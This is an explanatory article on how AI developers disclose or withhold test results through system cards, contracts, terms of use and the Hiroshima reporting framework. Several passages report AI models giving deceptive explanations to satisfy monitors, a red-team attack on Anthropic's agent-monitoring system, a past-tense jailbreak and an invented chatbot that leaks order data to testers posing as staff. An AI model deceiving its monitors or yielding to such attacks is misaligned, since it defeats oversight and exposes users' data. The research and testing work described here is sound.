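# Why AI developers withhold test results, and how contracts and terms of use decide what users see

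## What AI developers test and who can receive the results

An AI developer is a company or laboratory that trains AI models and makes products out of them. Before a release, and often after it, the developer's staff measure what a model can do, how often it makes mistakes and how easily someone could use it to cause harm. A test result is what they or an outside evaluator find. The developer publishes some results in a document that accompanies the launch, shares others with a customer or a government office, sometimes under a promise of secrecy, and keeps many internal.

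Most of the argument over disclosure concerns general-purpose AI, which can write, translate, program and answer questions instead of doing one fixed job. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with advice from a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. They distinguish a model from the system around it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. Developers can test either. After the initial training, they typically alternate between adjusting a model and testing it until it meets their specification. A finished model therefore has many test results, and a launch document can include only some of them.

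### Kinds of test

A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models on the same questions. MMLU, for instance, consists of undergraduate-level exam questions in subjects from chemistry to law. Leading models now score over 90% on it, and when most scores are that high, readers can learn little from a benchmark about which model is better.

Tests for dangerous capabilities measure whether a model has knowledge or skills that would help someone do serious harm, such as mounting a cyberattack or making a biological weapon. A tester might ask a model to find the mistake in the kind of laboratory procedure that beginners fail at. The results can change how a company releases a model. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully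 help novices develop biological weapons.

In red teaming, people or programs attack a system to try to make it fail or misbehave. Researchers have bypassed a model's safety training just by rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense. Red teamers, unlike a fixed benchmark, can adapt to the system they are testing. But finding no failures is weak evidence of safety, especially when the team had little time or limited access.

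Bias and privacy tests examine how a model treats particular people. A tester can submit the same job application under two names and compare the answers, or try to get the model to reveal a real person's telephone number from its training data. These tests get less attention in the literature on advanced AI. Bengio and colleagues left bias and privacy out of the 2026 edition to concentrate on newly emerging risks, and only a minority of developers' published safety frameworks cover unlawful discrimination.

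Some tests use one customer's data and task. A hospital that wants a model to summarise its discharge letters will learn more from testing it on a few hundred of those letters than from its MMLU score. General scores can mislead badly here. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers adjusted language models to sound warm and empathetic. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions, so a customer who asked for the friendly tone and checked only the benchmarks would have missed the errors.

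### The parts of a result

A developer can disclose some information about a test and withhold the rest. Suppose it gives a model 300 questions about laboratory work with viruses. The developer could separately disclose that it ran the test, the headline score, the method (the prompts, the number of attempts, and whether the safeguards were on), the questions themselves, the answers that worried the testers, and what management then decided about the release.

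The easiest thing for a developer to disclose is that it tested a model. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm, did not count such statements when it reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers had released between 2021 and September 2026. It looked for a specific safety result tied to a named model and found one for 31 releases, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Only nine releases had such a result at or before launch. For 813, the firm found no safety disclosure of any kind, though the companies may have tested privately. The firm gave no matching figure for American developers, so the study does not show how the two countries compare.

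Published test results usually omit details needed to repeat the test. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered more than 100,000 reported results for 5,816 models and checked whether they included the settings a second tester would need, such as the wording of the prompt and the "temperature", which controls the randomness of a model's output. At least one such setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported a result, developers had provided 0.0% of these settings and outside parties 16.6%. The figures depend on what a community repository has collected, so a setting that a developer published elsewhere may count as missing. Including such settings could reduce the reported gaps considerably without reversing the findings.

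The missing detail matters because a score can mean several things. Reuel and colleagues traced the claim that GPT-5 reaches 0.994 "on MATH" to its accuracy on the advanced-mathematics portion of MATH-500, one benchmark in a composite index. They also found that each of 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had a result from only one party, so readers usually have nothing to check a score against. When several organisations had measured the same thing, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time.

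If test questions are on the internet, developers may train later models on them, deliberately or not, and the score then measures memory. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose and found that none adequately reported how far its training data overlapped with its tests. Questions about weapons may also contain hazardous information. Both risks are decent reasons to withhold the questions while publishing the score, but they don't justify withholding the temperature setting.

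A developer can also describe the failures it found in general terms without revealing how to reproduce them. In March 2026, an employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools and little supervision). *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the exercise uncovered several previously unknown vulnerabilities, but does not explain how to exploit them.

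A developer can also announce a release decision without the detailed test results behind it. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would hold back its GPT-6.1 Astra model over safety concerns. The model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to the heading of CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). From that phrase the public learns the decision and the general reason for it, but not what the standard was or how far short the model fell.

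Most of the test results that the public receives come in a system card, a document in which a developer describes a model or system and reports some of its test results. Some developers call it a model card, and *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) uses "model report" for both. Developers now commonly publish these documents, but there is no settled form. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), which proposes a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, notes that the details developers include show little consistency.

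### The possible recipients

Seven groups might receive part of a test result. Some have a contract with the developer and others don't. A recipient's claim to information, or duty to keep it confidential, often comes from such a contract.

| Recipient | Contract with the developer | Usual route to results |
|---|---|---|
| Internal staff | Yes, an employment contract | Internal reports and briefings |
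| Government bodies | Usually none, unless the body buys the system or signs a testing agreement | Legal reporting duties, or access that the developer grants voluntarily |
| Outside evaluators | Yes, when the developer gives them special access | Their own tests and the developer's records |
| Customers | Yes | Contract documents and their own tests |
| End users | Yes for the developer's own product; often only with the customer for anyone else's | Terms of use, user guides, notices in the product |
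| Affected persons | No | Whatever is public |
| The public | No | System cards and press reports |

Employees see the most test results, but they don't automatically see all of them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of 12 developers' safety policies, reports that Anthropic committed to sharing summaries of its evaluations with employees and the public, and to informing government entities, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. OpenAI's employees could ask for summaries of test results. What employees know sometimes also reaches the public through the press. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* relays a report by the news outlet Axios, based on more than two dozen sources familiar with internal discussions at the two companies. The sources said the most advanced internal models were giving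 deceptive explanations meant to satisfy the people monitoring them. Because the sources are unnamed, their account is weak evidence about the models, though it is better evidence that employees have concerns about systems the public cannot examine.

Governments receive test results either because the law requires it or because developers choose to share them. The EU's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 require developers to share information about risks in some cases. Voluntary arrangements can end. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, would not get to test new ones from either company. It would be the second time within a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. According to the review of safety frameworks, Google DeepMind's policy was only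 to "aim" to inform the authorities when a model reached a critical level of capability and posed a material risk to public safety.

An outside evaluator is a body other than the developer that tests the system or reviews the developer's own tests. Developers worry that evaluators who work for several companies will carry know-how from one to the next, even unintentionally. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) lists the non-disclosure agreement, a contract in which the recipient of information promises not to pass it on, as one remedy. An evaluator bound by such an agreement may be unable to disclose much of what it learns. Charnock and colleagues set out a scale for what the public might hear of such a review: nothing, a statement that it took place, a summary, or a detailed report. Where a review falls on that scale depends heavily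 on the terms the two sides agreed beforehand. None of the 12 developers in the review of safety frameworks had committed to letting outsiders write their reports independently and without suppression.

Customers and end users connect a developer's model to the people it affects. For example, a recruitment firm might build a tool for sorting job applications on top of a developer's model. The firm is the customer, an organisation that contracts with the developer. The recruiter who operates the tool is the end user. The applicant is the affected person, someone the system affects who has no contract with either company. Of the three, the applicant has the most at stake in a bias test but the weakest claim to see the results.

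Most people in the upper part of that chain receive two documents, the terms of use and a user guide. The terms of use are the standard contract that users accept, and they set the permitted uses, disclaimers and liability. The user guide, which EU law calls "instructions for use", explains how to use the system and where it is unreliable. A large customer may also negotiate its own technical document, with test results for its task.

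### The disagreement over disclosure

The usual legal ground for withholding test results is trade secrecy, which covers information that has value because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to protect. Bengio and colleagues accept that limits on disclosure are sometimes necessary to protect trade secrets and intellectual property, but they also write that low transparency makes it harder for independent researchers and policymakers to study general-purpose AI. They don't say how to weigh these concerns, since their report makes no policy recommendations. Their statement applies to how developers build, safeguard and deploy models as well as to test results, so a reader could accept it for training methods but reject it for error rates.

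Some evidence suggests that AI developers have become more secretive. Wan and colleagues report that the average transparency score in their index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The drop partly reflects changes they made to the indicators and the set of companies between the two editions. But they also found that some companies had stopped disclosing things they once disclosed, which those changes do not explain.

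There are three positions on who should see an AI developer's test results. Some people would let the developer decide, including through its contracts, arguing that results can expose valuable know-how or help attackers. Others want results published so that anyone can check them, including people who will never sign a contract with the developer. A third group would show the full results only to regulators and outside evaluators, who would have to keep them secret. The three groups disagree about whether competition leads developers to publish voluntarily, whether disclosure to customers protects end users and other affected people, whether terms of use stop customers and researchers from publishing their own tests, and whether the law can require disclosure without exposing secrets.

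## How terms of use, user guides and customer documents divide the results

A company that finds a fault in its AI system can tell people about it in any of several documents. The document it chooses determines who learns of the fault, and whether they see the test figures or only a warning. Much of what outsiders know about these choices comes from companies' voluntary answers to a questionnaire from the Hiroshima AI Process, an initiative of the Group of Seven (G7) large advanced economies. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, publishes the answers online. Salesforce's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is one set of answers, and the other companies' reports have the same title.

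### What each document does with a test result

Some test results never leave the company because its staff fix the faults the tests reveal. Salesforce, which sells software for managing sales and customer service, wrote that it passes test results to the relevant teams, who improve the model or build new guardrails (controls that block or filter unwanted behaviour). Users benefit from a successful fix without hearing about the test. When a fix works only partly, the company has to decide what to tell people about the remaining faults.

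A developer can respond to a model's weakness by prohibiting, in its terms of use, the uses in which that weakness would matter most. Salesforce prohibits customers from using its generative AI for automated decisions with legal effects, individual advice of the kind licensed professionals give, or predictions of someone's protected characteristics. It also says the tools are not intended for uses that could cause death or serious injury. Customers can't tell from these rules how the models performed. Salesforce may have prohibited automated decisions with legal effects because its models made too many mistakes, because the law restricts such decisions, or because it feared lawsuits. The same list prohibits dating apps, probably for reasons other than poor test results.

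The terms also settle who pays when something goes wrong. In a disclaimer, the supplier declines to promise something, such as accurate answers. A limit on liability caps what the customer can recover, for example at the fees it paid over the past year. A supplier could use the same wording for a system that fails once in fifty conversations and one that fails once in a million. So although a poor test result gives the supplier a reason to want stricter terms, the customer can't tell from strict terms that the system tested poorly.

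Companies also use contracts to set duties and precautions. Salesforce requires its customers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI feature. In the terms of use for some of its systems, NTT (2025), a Japanese telecommunications company, includes precautions against output that relies on copyrighted material. KDDI (2025), another Japanese telecommunications company, publishes the terms for services open to the public, but gives the terms for its advanced AI systems to their users instead of publishing them. A business still choosing a supplier might therefore not know which uses KDDI prohibits until it starts negotiating.

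A user guide is for the person who operates the system, so the developer can turn a test result into advice. NTT tests its systems for hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and uses the findings to warn users. It also provides guidelines and explanatory sessions for users of its retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems, which look up documents before they answer. A clerk who learns that a system sometimes invents invoice numbers can check them, which may help her more than an overall error rate would. But without a rate she can't judge whether to check every number or one in twenty.

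Warnings become less useful as a company applies them more widely. Salesforce requires every AI feature to include a disclaimer or notice about generative AI and its inherent risks, so users can't tell from the warning which features did badly in tests.

A customer who wants the figures themselves may get them in a document written for that customer alone. Fujitsu (2025), a Japanese technology company that sells mainly to businesses and public bodies, says that during the contract process it gives customers the model's accuracy, precision and recall, an evaluation of its vulnerabilities, and measures against bias. For a model that looks for fraudulent payments, precision is the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent, and recall is the share of fraudulent payments that the model flags. Fujitsu provides this information "according to the customer's required level", so a customer who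 doesn't ask about recall could sign without learning how much fraud the model misses.

Customers can also test models themselves. Fujitsu offers them a separate environment where they can check a model's fairness on their own data. Hitachi supplies AI-based systems to companies and government agencies, and its process includes acceptance testing by the customer (Hitachi, 2025). The contract determines whether customers may publish what they find.

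A supplier can attach a confidentiality clause to a technical document, or ask the customer to sign a non-disclosure agreement before seeing it. It can also put its documents in an online portal where visitors see the titles but must accept the agreement to open anything. Customers then get detailed results quickly and the supplier knows who has read them, but people who might have learned the results second-hand don't hear them. Unless the agreement makes an exception, a retailer that finds a chatbot's failure rate in the portal can't repeat it to its shoppers, and a journalist who signs to see the document can't report what is in it.

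People who have no contract with the developer can read a public model card. SoftBank (2025) publishes the training environments, structures and limitations of its publicly available models in model cards. A card can also be part of a contract. Salesforce's list of AI resources for customers classes the cards for its own models as "Documentation" under the customer's main services agreement. If a contract also contains a promise that the product will work as the documentation describes, an exact error rate in a card could become a commitment, and a customer might have a claim if the rate later rose, so vaguer wording is less risky for the supplier.

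### A chatbot that fails 23 of 1,000 hostile prompts

In an invented example, a developer sells a customer-service chatbot to an online shop. Before delivery, the developer's red team sends the chatbot 1,000 hostile prompts, once each, and counts 23 failures. In 14 cases the chatbot promises a refund that the shop's policy doesn't allow, in six it reveals details of another shopper's order, and in three it insults the tester. All six leaks come from a group of 40 prompts in which the tester pretends to work for the shop. The developer can't fully fix the problem before launch and decides to release the chatbot anyway.

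| Document | Invented wording | What readers can't learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal report | 23 failures in 1,000 prompts: 14 unauthorised refunds, 6 leaks of order data, 3 insults. All leaks came from the 40 prompts posing as staff. Prompts and answers attached. | How the chatbot will behave with real shoppers |
| Customer document, under a non-disclosure agreement | The system gave an unacceptable answer to 2.3% of 1,000 hostile prompts. Failures included unauthorised refunds and disclosure of order data. | The prompts, the number of leaks, and the link between leaks and posing as staff |
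| User guide | The assistant may offer refunds outside your policy or reveal order details. Review refunds before paying them, and require shoppers to log in. | How often either failure happens |
| Terms of use | The customer shall not use the service for binding refund decisions without human review. Output may be inaccurate. The provider's total liability shall not exceed the fees paid in the previous 12 months. | That the developer ran a test, or that the chatbot can leak order data |
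| Public card | We red-teamed the assistant before release. It responded safely to more than 97% of hostile prompts. | What happened in the remaining cases |

The customer document leaves out the most useful detail in the internal report. The chatbot failed on 2.3% of all prompts, but it leaked order data on six of the 40 prompts in which the sender claimed to be staff (15%). Someone who sees only the average may conclude that leaks are rare. If the shop knew this detail, it could stop the chatbot from accepting claims to be staff, or remove its access to order data. The developer could have described the pattern in the customer document and still withheld the exact prompts.

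The shop can still use the 2.3% figure to estimate how often its chatbot will fail. If 200 conversations a month contain a hostile prompt like those in the test, the shop should expect about five failures a month (200 × 0.023 = 4.6). Because the customer document includes the number of prompts, the shop can also judge how precise the estimate is. If the prompts were a random sample of the attacks the chatbot will face, a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would run from about 1.5% to 3.4%. With only 100 prompts, the interval would be much wider.

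An attacker who keeps trying has a better than 2.3% chance of succeeding. If each attempt had an independent 2.3% chance, the chance of at least one success in 30 attempts would be 1 − 0.977^30, or about 50%. This is only a rough estimate, because real attempts aren't independent: people learn from a failure or repeat the same mistake. Someone who has only the user guide or the terms of use can't make even this rough estimate.

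Shop staff can follow the user guide's advice to review refunds and require a login without knowing anything about red teaming, and those two steps might prevent most of the harm. The terms of use matter more after something has gone wrong. If the chatbot promises someone a £400 refund and the shop didn't review it, the shop may have broken the contract, and the developer has grounds to refuse compensation. The shop's lawyers could read every clause without learning that the developer had seen this failure 14 times before the sale.

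The sentence in the public card is accurate, since the chatbot handled 97.7% of the prompts safely, but it gives a favourable impression because readers can't tell that the failures included leaks of personal data. Salesforce acknowledges that toxicity scores have a similar weakness, because they can't show how often a system will produce toxic content or how severe that content will be. The developer could have added the types of failure to the card in a few words. If the chatbot revealed a shopper's order details, she could find nothing more specific than the 97% figure, and she could find that only by knowing whose chatbot the shop was using.

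### What companies reported under the Hiroshima process

The reporting framework opened on 7 February 2025, according to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a policy group. Seventeen organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, published reports in the first wave that April. Question 3.a asks whether an organisation publishes clear reports or technical documentation on what its advanced AI systems can do, where they fall short and which uses suit them. Part iii of the question then asks which of the following its public documents include:

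- details and results of evaluations for safety, security and societal risks, including risks to human rights;
- assessments of the system's effects and risks, such as bias, discrimination and threats to privacy;
- results of red teaming or other tests of whether the system is ready to leave development;
- what the system can do, and significant limitations that affect which uses are appropriate;
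- other technical documentation and instructions for use.

Companies answer in their own words and can skip an item without stating whether they publish it. Nine companies' answers from 2025 vary a lot. SoftBank named three of the items: safety evaluations, capabilities and limitations, and other documentation. Salesforce named only technical documentation and instructions for use. ABEJA (2025), a smaller Japanese AI company, pointed to its procedures for building a training dataset, where it describes how it handles bias and privacy. NEC (2025), a Japanese technology company, named its published principles on AI and human rights. Hitachi linked to principles, articles and policies, and KDDI described its terms of use. Fujitsu and NTT described what they tell customers, and Rakuten (2025), a Japanese internet company, wrote that it planned to release the documents the law requires.

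In this answer, none of the nine listed red-teaming results among their public documents, though several described red teaming elsewhere in their reports. SoftBank, for instance, tests for harmful output, bias and privacy violations, and uses the findings in further training.

Salesforce published some red-teaming figures in another answer. By September 2024 it had run 19 internal and two external exercises. Testing before launch had helped it reduce toxic, biased or unsafe outputs by 35% in an AI marketing feature, and a project with a partner had reduced biased outputs from 69% to 4%. The partner project's figures are more informative because they include the rate after the repair. A 35% reduction could mean a fall from 20% to 13%, which would leave a serious problem, or from 2% to 1.3%. Salesforce didn't give the number of prompts for either result, so readers can't judge how precise the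 figures are.

Companies that sell mainly to other businesses tended to describe disclosing results to each customer separately. NEC customarily reports and explains the outcome of risk evaluations to each customer that receives a system, and makes improvements if there are problems. It doesn't disclose the content, scope or frequency of these reports, so outsiders can't check whether all customers get the same results or whether any get figures. NEC uses its own dataset to inspect AI for bias before shipment, so it evidently has bias results, but it named no public document that contains them. It handles incidents similarly, explaining them to customers but not sharing them publicly.

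NTT gives customers of its RAG systems test results for the area of business in which they will use the system. Its internal teams check these systems, which it builds for particular organisations, whereas it seeks outside red teaming for language models that the general public uses. So a business customer may receive detailed results that no one outside NTT has checked.

A supplier that builds on someone else's model has fewer test results to pass on. Hitachi doesn't develop large language models, so it doesn't commission outside assessments of them. It does have an organisation independent of the development process verify the quality of the AI-based systems it supplies. Customers who want the underlying model's safety test results depend on what its developer has published or given to Hitachi, unless they or Hitachi test the model again.

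Individual companies also divide their information between public and private documents. SoftBank limited its statement about model cards to publicly available models, and KDDI publishes terms only for services that anyone can use. ABEJA shares information about vulnerabilities and incidents on the screen of its hosted products, and in a public repository for the models it releases openly. It also publishes risk evaluation results on blogs. Public disclosure makes sense for a model that anyone can download, because most of its users will never negotiate a contract with the developer or receive a private report.

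Open release doesn't guarantee an informative answer, however. Rakuten has released several models openly but answered "N/A" when asked in the questionnaire how it shares the outcomes of risk evaluations with others. It may have published test results alongside the models without mentioning them in its answer.

The companies gave few reasons for keeping results out of public documents. Fujitsu began its answer by explaining that it sells to companies and administrative organisations, which is a reason to write for customers first but not a reason to keep the results from other people later. Rakuten and KDDI mentioned trade secrets in answers about training data. In their answers on transparency, none of the nine companies applied that argument to test results or wrote that publishing results would help attackers. The companies weren't asked for reasons, so they may have left some out.

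### How reliable the company reports are

Nine reports can't represent the industry. Eight of the companies are Japanese, and several sell mainly to businesses. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also filed reports in 2025, and developers like them commonly publish system cards. Companies that volunteer for a transparency exercise may also be more open than those that don't, so secrecy may be more common elsewhere than these answers suggest.

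The reports are short and cover many topics. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists ABEJA's at 10 pages and Hitachi's at 18. The questionnaire has seven sections, which range from identifying risks to supporting the United Nations' development goals, so test results could take up only a small part of a report even if a company wanted to publish them there. Introducing its analysis of reports from 20 organisations, the OECD described "a cultural shift towards voluntary transparency". The nine reports support that description for policies and procedures, but they contain very few test results.

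The answers may also be out of date. In March 2026, the OECD announced on its page *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2026) that it was streamlining the framework and would soon release version 2.0. IT Brief Australia reported that an informal task force led by the OECD had developed the new version and that Microsoft, which reports under the framework, had contributed. During the pilot of version 2.0, the OECD invited organisations that develop advanced AI systems to take part, and it now also invites companies that deploy or provide such systems. The OECD now lists reports dated 2 October 2026 from NEC, NTT, Fujitsu, Hitachi, KDDI, Rakuten and Salesforce, and any of these companies may have changed its practice since 2025.

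The OECD publishes companies' answers without reviewing, verifying or redacting them, and holds each company responsible for the accuracy of its own report. Readers therefore have only NTT's word that it gives test results to customers. The OECD also tells companies not to include confidential or proprietary information. This is a sensible rule for a public website, but it makes the reports weak evidence about what customers receive. A supplier that gives customers detailed failure rates under a non-disclosure agreement must leave those rates out, so its report could look much like that of one that gives customers no figures.

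## The case for keeping test results confidential

In their answers to the Hiroshima questionnaire, companies said little about why they keep test results out of public documents, but developers have given reasons elsewhere. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which describes how the company assesses catastrophic risks, lists four reasons for removing passages from its public Risk Reports: legal duties (including contracts with third parties), intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. The list is explicitly incomplete. Developers might also fear lawsuits or want to keep test questions out of training data.

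Each of these is a good reason to withhold part of a result, but a developer can also use it to withhold the rest.

### Trade secrets

Suppose a developer spends a year developing a quick test for whether a model is secretly sabotaging code. If it publishes the procedure, rivals can use it the next day without paying for the research. They might fix their own models sooner and win customers from the developer. A developer that expects this may invest less in new tests, so secrecy could in principle lead to better testing.

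US law protects such information as a trade secret if it is secret, is valuable because it is secret, and its holder takes reasonable precautions to protect it. Information that others can readily find out for themselves does not qualify, according to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But a lot of information could qualify, and Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, mentions procedures, research ideas and "knowledge of what does not work". Even the fact that a company has achieved a particular capability could qualify, if the company treats it as secret and would lose its competitive edge by revealing it.

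Developers usually have a weak case for keeping a score confidential when the model is already on sale, because outsiders can often measure it themselves. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tested how well 16 models from six developers followed published rules of behaviour. They generated 2,360 prompts from the rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and had language models judge the answers, without access to any developer's internal records. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84% on Anthropic's rules. The measurements were imperfect. In one case, the judges marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR, because OpenAI's rule asked for a disclaimer and generic advice. Developers have a better case for withholding scores from tests on an unreleased model, or on a released one with its safeguards switched off, because outsiders can't repeat those tests.

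The argument is strongest for methods. Hattingh imagines a new and very efficient testing procedure that a competitor could reconstruct from even a one-sentence summary of its basic premise. But methods are also what outsiders most need to interpret a score. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results. Some depended on internal testing frameworks and proprietary methods, others on large computing budgets or on settings unavailable to the public. Simula also noted that such practices are common across the industry and that Anthropic disclosed more about model comparisons than OpenAI and Google did in the cards it reviewed.

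A list of failures is a harder case for trade secret law. If a developer learns that a training technique doesn't work, a rival could save months by knowing it too, and the law protects that kind of value. A rival might also learn something from a list of prompts that make a finished chatbot leak order data, but the developer would lose money mainly because buyers went elsewhere. It is doubtful whether a company should be able to claim as a trade secret that its product is worse than customers think.

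Publishing a result ends its trade secret protection because a trade secret must, by definition, be secret. Once the result is generally known, the developer can't make it secret again by deleting the page. The developer can, however, keep the protection while showing the result to a customer who signs a non-disclosure agreement, which is one reason to put figures in a customer document instead of a public card. The requirement to take precautions also encourages companies to mark too much as confidential, because they may lose protection for a document they handle carelessly but lose almost nothing by marking a worthless one.

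Outsiders usually can't tell whether information a company keeps confidential qualifies as a trade secret. As *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* explains, someone would have to examine the information to find out, but disclosing it for that purpose could destroy the secret. In one dispute over supposedly proprietary breathalyser software, the code turned out to consist mainly of general algorithms that arguably didn't qualify. Hattingh points out that the question is often settled only when the parties argue about it in court, and until then a company has every incentive to assume that its information qualifies.

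There is also some evidence that a developer could publish much more than the average company does without giving up its business. IBM scored 95 out of 100 in the transparency index by Wan and colleagues, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. IBM sells mainly to businesses, and companies that do so generally scored better, so its example may not carry over to a developer that competes for consumers.

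### Security

A successful dangerous-capability test can produce something an attacker would want. If a red teamer finds a prompt that makes a model explain how to culture a pathogen, anyone who reads the prompt can try it immediately, while the developer may need weeks to retrain the model or build a filter. Even a vague report might cause harm by giving someone a new idea.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, has set out the developers' position on biological tests in some detail. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) warns that reports "may unwittingly increase the very risks they seek to better understand". It recommends dividing the information three ways:

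- The public would normally get the research question, the general method, an example task, the main findings and the study's limitations.
- Trusted experts, government agencies and other developers would also get detailed methods, fully specified threat models (accounts of who might cause harm and how) and a close analysis of the results.
- Only those who need it to protect the system would get details of specific vulnerabilities, private test datasets and training data.

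These guidelines allow more disclosure than a general appeal to security might suggest. The main findings would include the model's accuracy and a general risk level, before and after safeguards. A developer could also share details of a vulnerability more widely once it had fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

Anthropic gives the same reason in its policy, where it reserves the right to withhold information "that could be exploited to cause harm". It also promises to disclose that each redaction exists and to aim for a brief justification. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, gives an overall judgement for four kinds of catastrophic risk. It rates the risk from novel chemical or biological weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty, and the other three as very low, two of them with the qualification "not negligible". The table of contents also lists "[Appendix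 redacted]", so readers can ask about the appendix even though they don't know what is in it.

For a later report, Anthropic used one of its own models to check the draft for omissions and excessive redactions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the model had access to internal messages, documents and code, and finished in 24 minutes. Its review opened with a note about the conflict of interest. A check like this might catch careless redactions, but outsiders have little reason to trust a developer's own product to judge the developer's candour.

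Security is a good reason to withhold a working attack, but developers have also left out details that would be of little use to an attacker. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Meta's documentation for Llama 4 mentions expert-designed tests of whether the model could help people plan or carry out attacks, but doesn't disclose the tests' methods or scope. A terrorist would probably gain little from knowing, for example, that a test had 200 questions or that graduate students scored 60% on it.

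*STREAM (ChemBio)* shows how much a developer can safely report. Its creators consulted biosecurity specialists and people familiar with testing at the large AI companies, and changed or removed any requirement that these reviewers considered sensitive. The remaining 28 criteria include how many questions the test contained, who wrote the grading rules and whether the safeguards were on. The creators also give an example question about modifying a pathogen, with the pathogen's name and the laboratory steps redacted. Readers can still see that the model had to write a detailed protocol, that the four missing steps run to about 600 words, and that the question was roughly average in difficulty for the test.

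Without such details, readers often can't interpret the results. Epoch AI, a research group, found in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that benchmarks were the only tests in use whose reported results readers could clearly interpret. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The developers hadn't provided enough information about the remaining tests to show what the measured performance meant.

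Another weakness of the Forum's approach is that its guidelines allow a developer to publish less when the results are worse. If a model crosses a danger threshold, researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish only the overall risk level, while some experts want extra transparency when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Adjusting disclosure this way makes sense for each document alone, but if a developer usually publishes its virology scores and leaves them out for one model, attackers may guess why. A developer could avoid this by deciding before the test which details to publish and keeping to that decision whatever the result.

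### Liability

A company's lawyers may object to publishing a failure rate that seems harmless to its engineers. What the company knew, and when, often matters in lawsuits over negligence or failure to warn. A dated system card can show both. It also gives plaintiffs a number from the company's own tests, which is much harder for the company to dispute than an estimate from the plaintiffs' expert witness.

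The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, used a system card as evidence in their lawsuit against OpenAI. Raine had talked to ChatGPT for months, mostly through the GPT-4o model. In August, OpenAI published a card for the newer GPT-5 that also included results for GPT-4o. According to the family's *First Amended Complaint*, GPT-4o had a perfect score on self-harm instructions when each test was a single prompt, but scored 73.5% when the tests used several rounds of conversation. The family argues that the gap shows OpenAI's earlier testing was inadequate, since people use the product in long conversations.

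These are allegations, and OpenAI disputes the central one. It told the court that a full reading of the chat history showed the death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). But a cautious lawyer would see a risk in publishing test results whoever wins, because OpenAI ran a more realistic test, published an unflattering result, and then saw that result appear in a complaint against it.

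The same complaint shows why secrecy is a poor defence. The family accuses OpenAI both of having the weakness and of concealing it from customers and regulators. On the day they sued, OpenAI wrote in a blog post that it had learned over time that its safeguards could be "less reliable in long interactions". The family argues that the company therefore knew of the problem. If a court accepted that argument, OpenAI would have been better off warning people earlier.

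A withheld result stays in the company's files, and a court can order the company to hand those files over. Confidentiality mainly protects a developer from lawsuits that nobody knows enough to bring. *STREAM (ChemBio)* cites Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug came off the market. Many patients faced a serious cardiovascular risk during that time, so although secrecy may have postponed Merck's legal problems, it also gave more people a reason to sue.

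The liability argument is stronger when applied to testing itself. If any unflattering result can appear in a legal complaint, developers may run fewer tests that could produce one. The public would then have less information, and developers would miss chances to fix faults. This is a real danger and a reason to consider some legal protection for companies that test thoroughly and publish the results. But a developer could also be sued for avoiding realistic tests. The Raine family, for example, criticizes OpenAI for relying on single-prompt tests.

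### Keeping tests valid

There is evidence that published test questions end up in training data. GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from Codeforces, a programming competition website, but none of ten recent ones. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues cite this as a sign that the model had memorised the older problems.

Questions can leak even if nobody posts them online. To test a commercial model, an evaluator usually sends the questions to the developer's servers, where the developer could log all of them and later use them in training.

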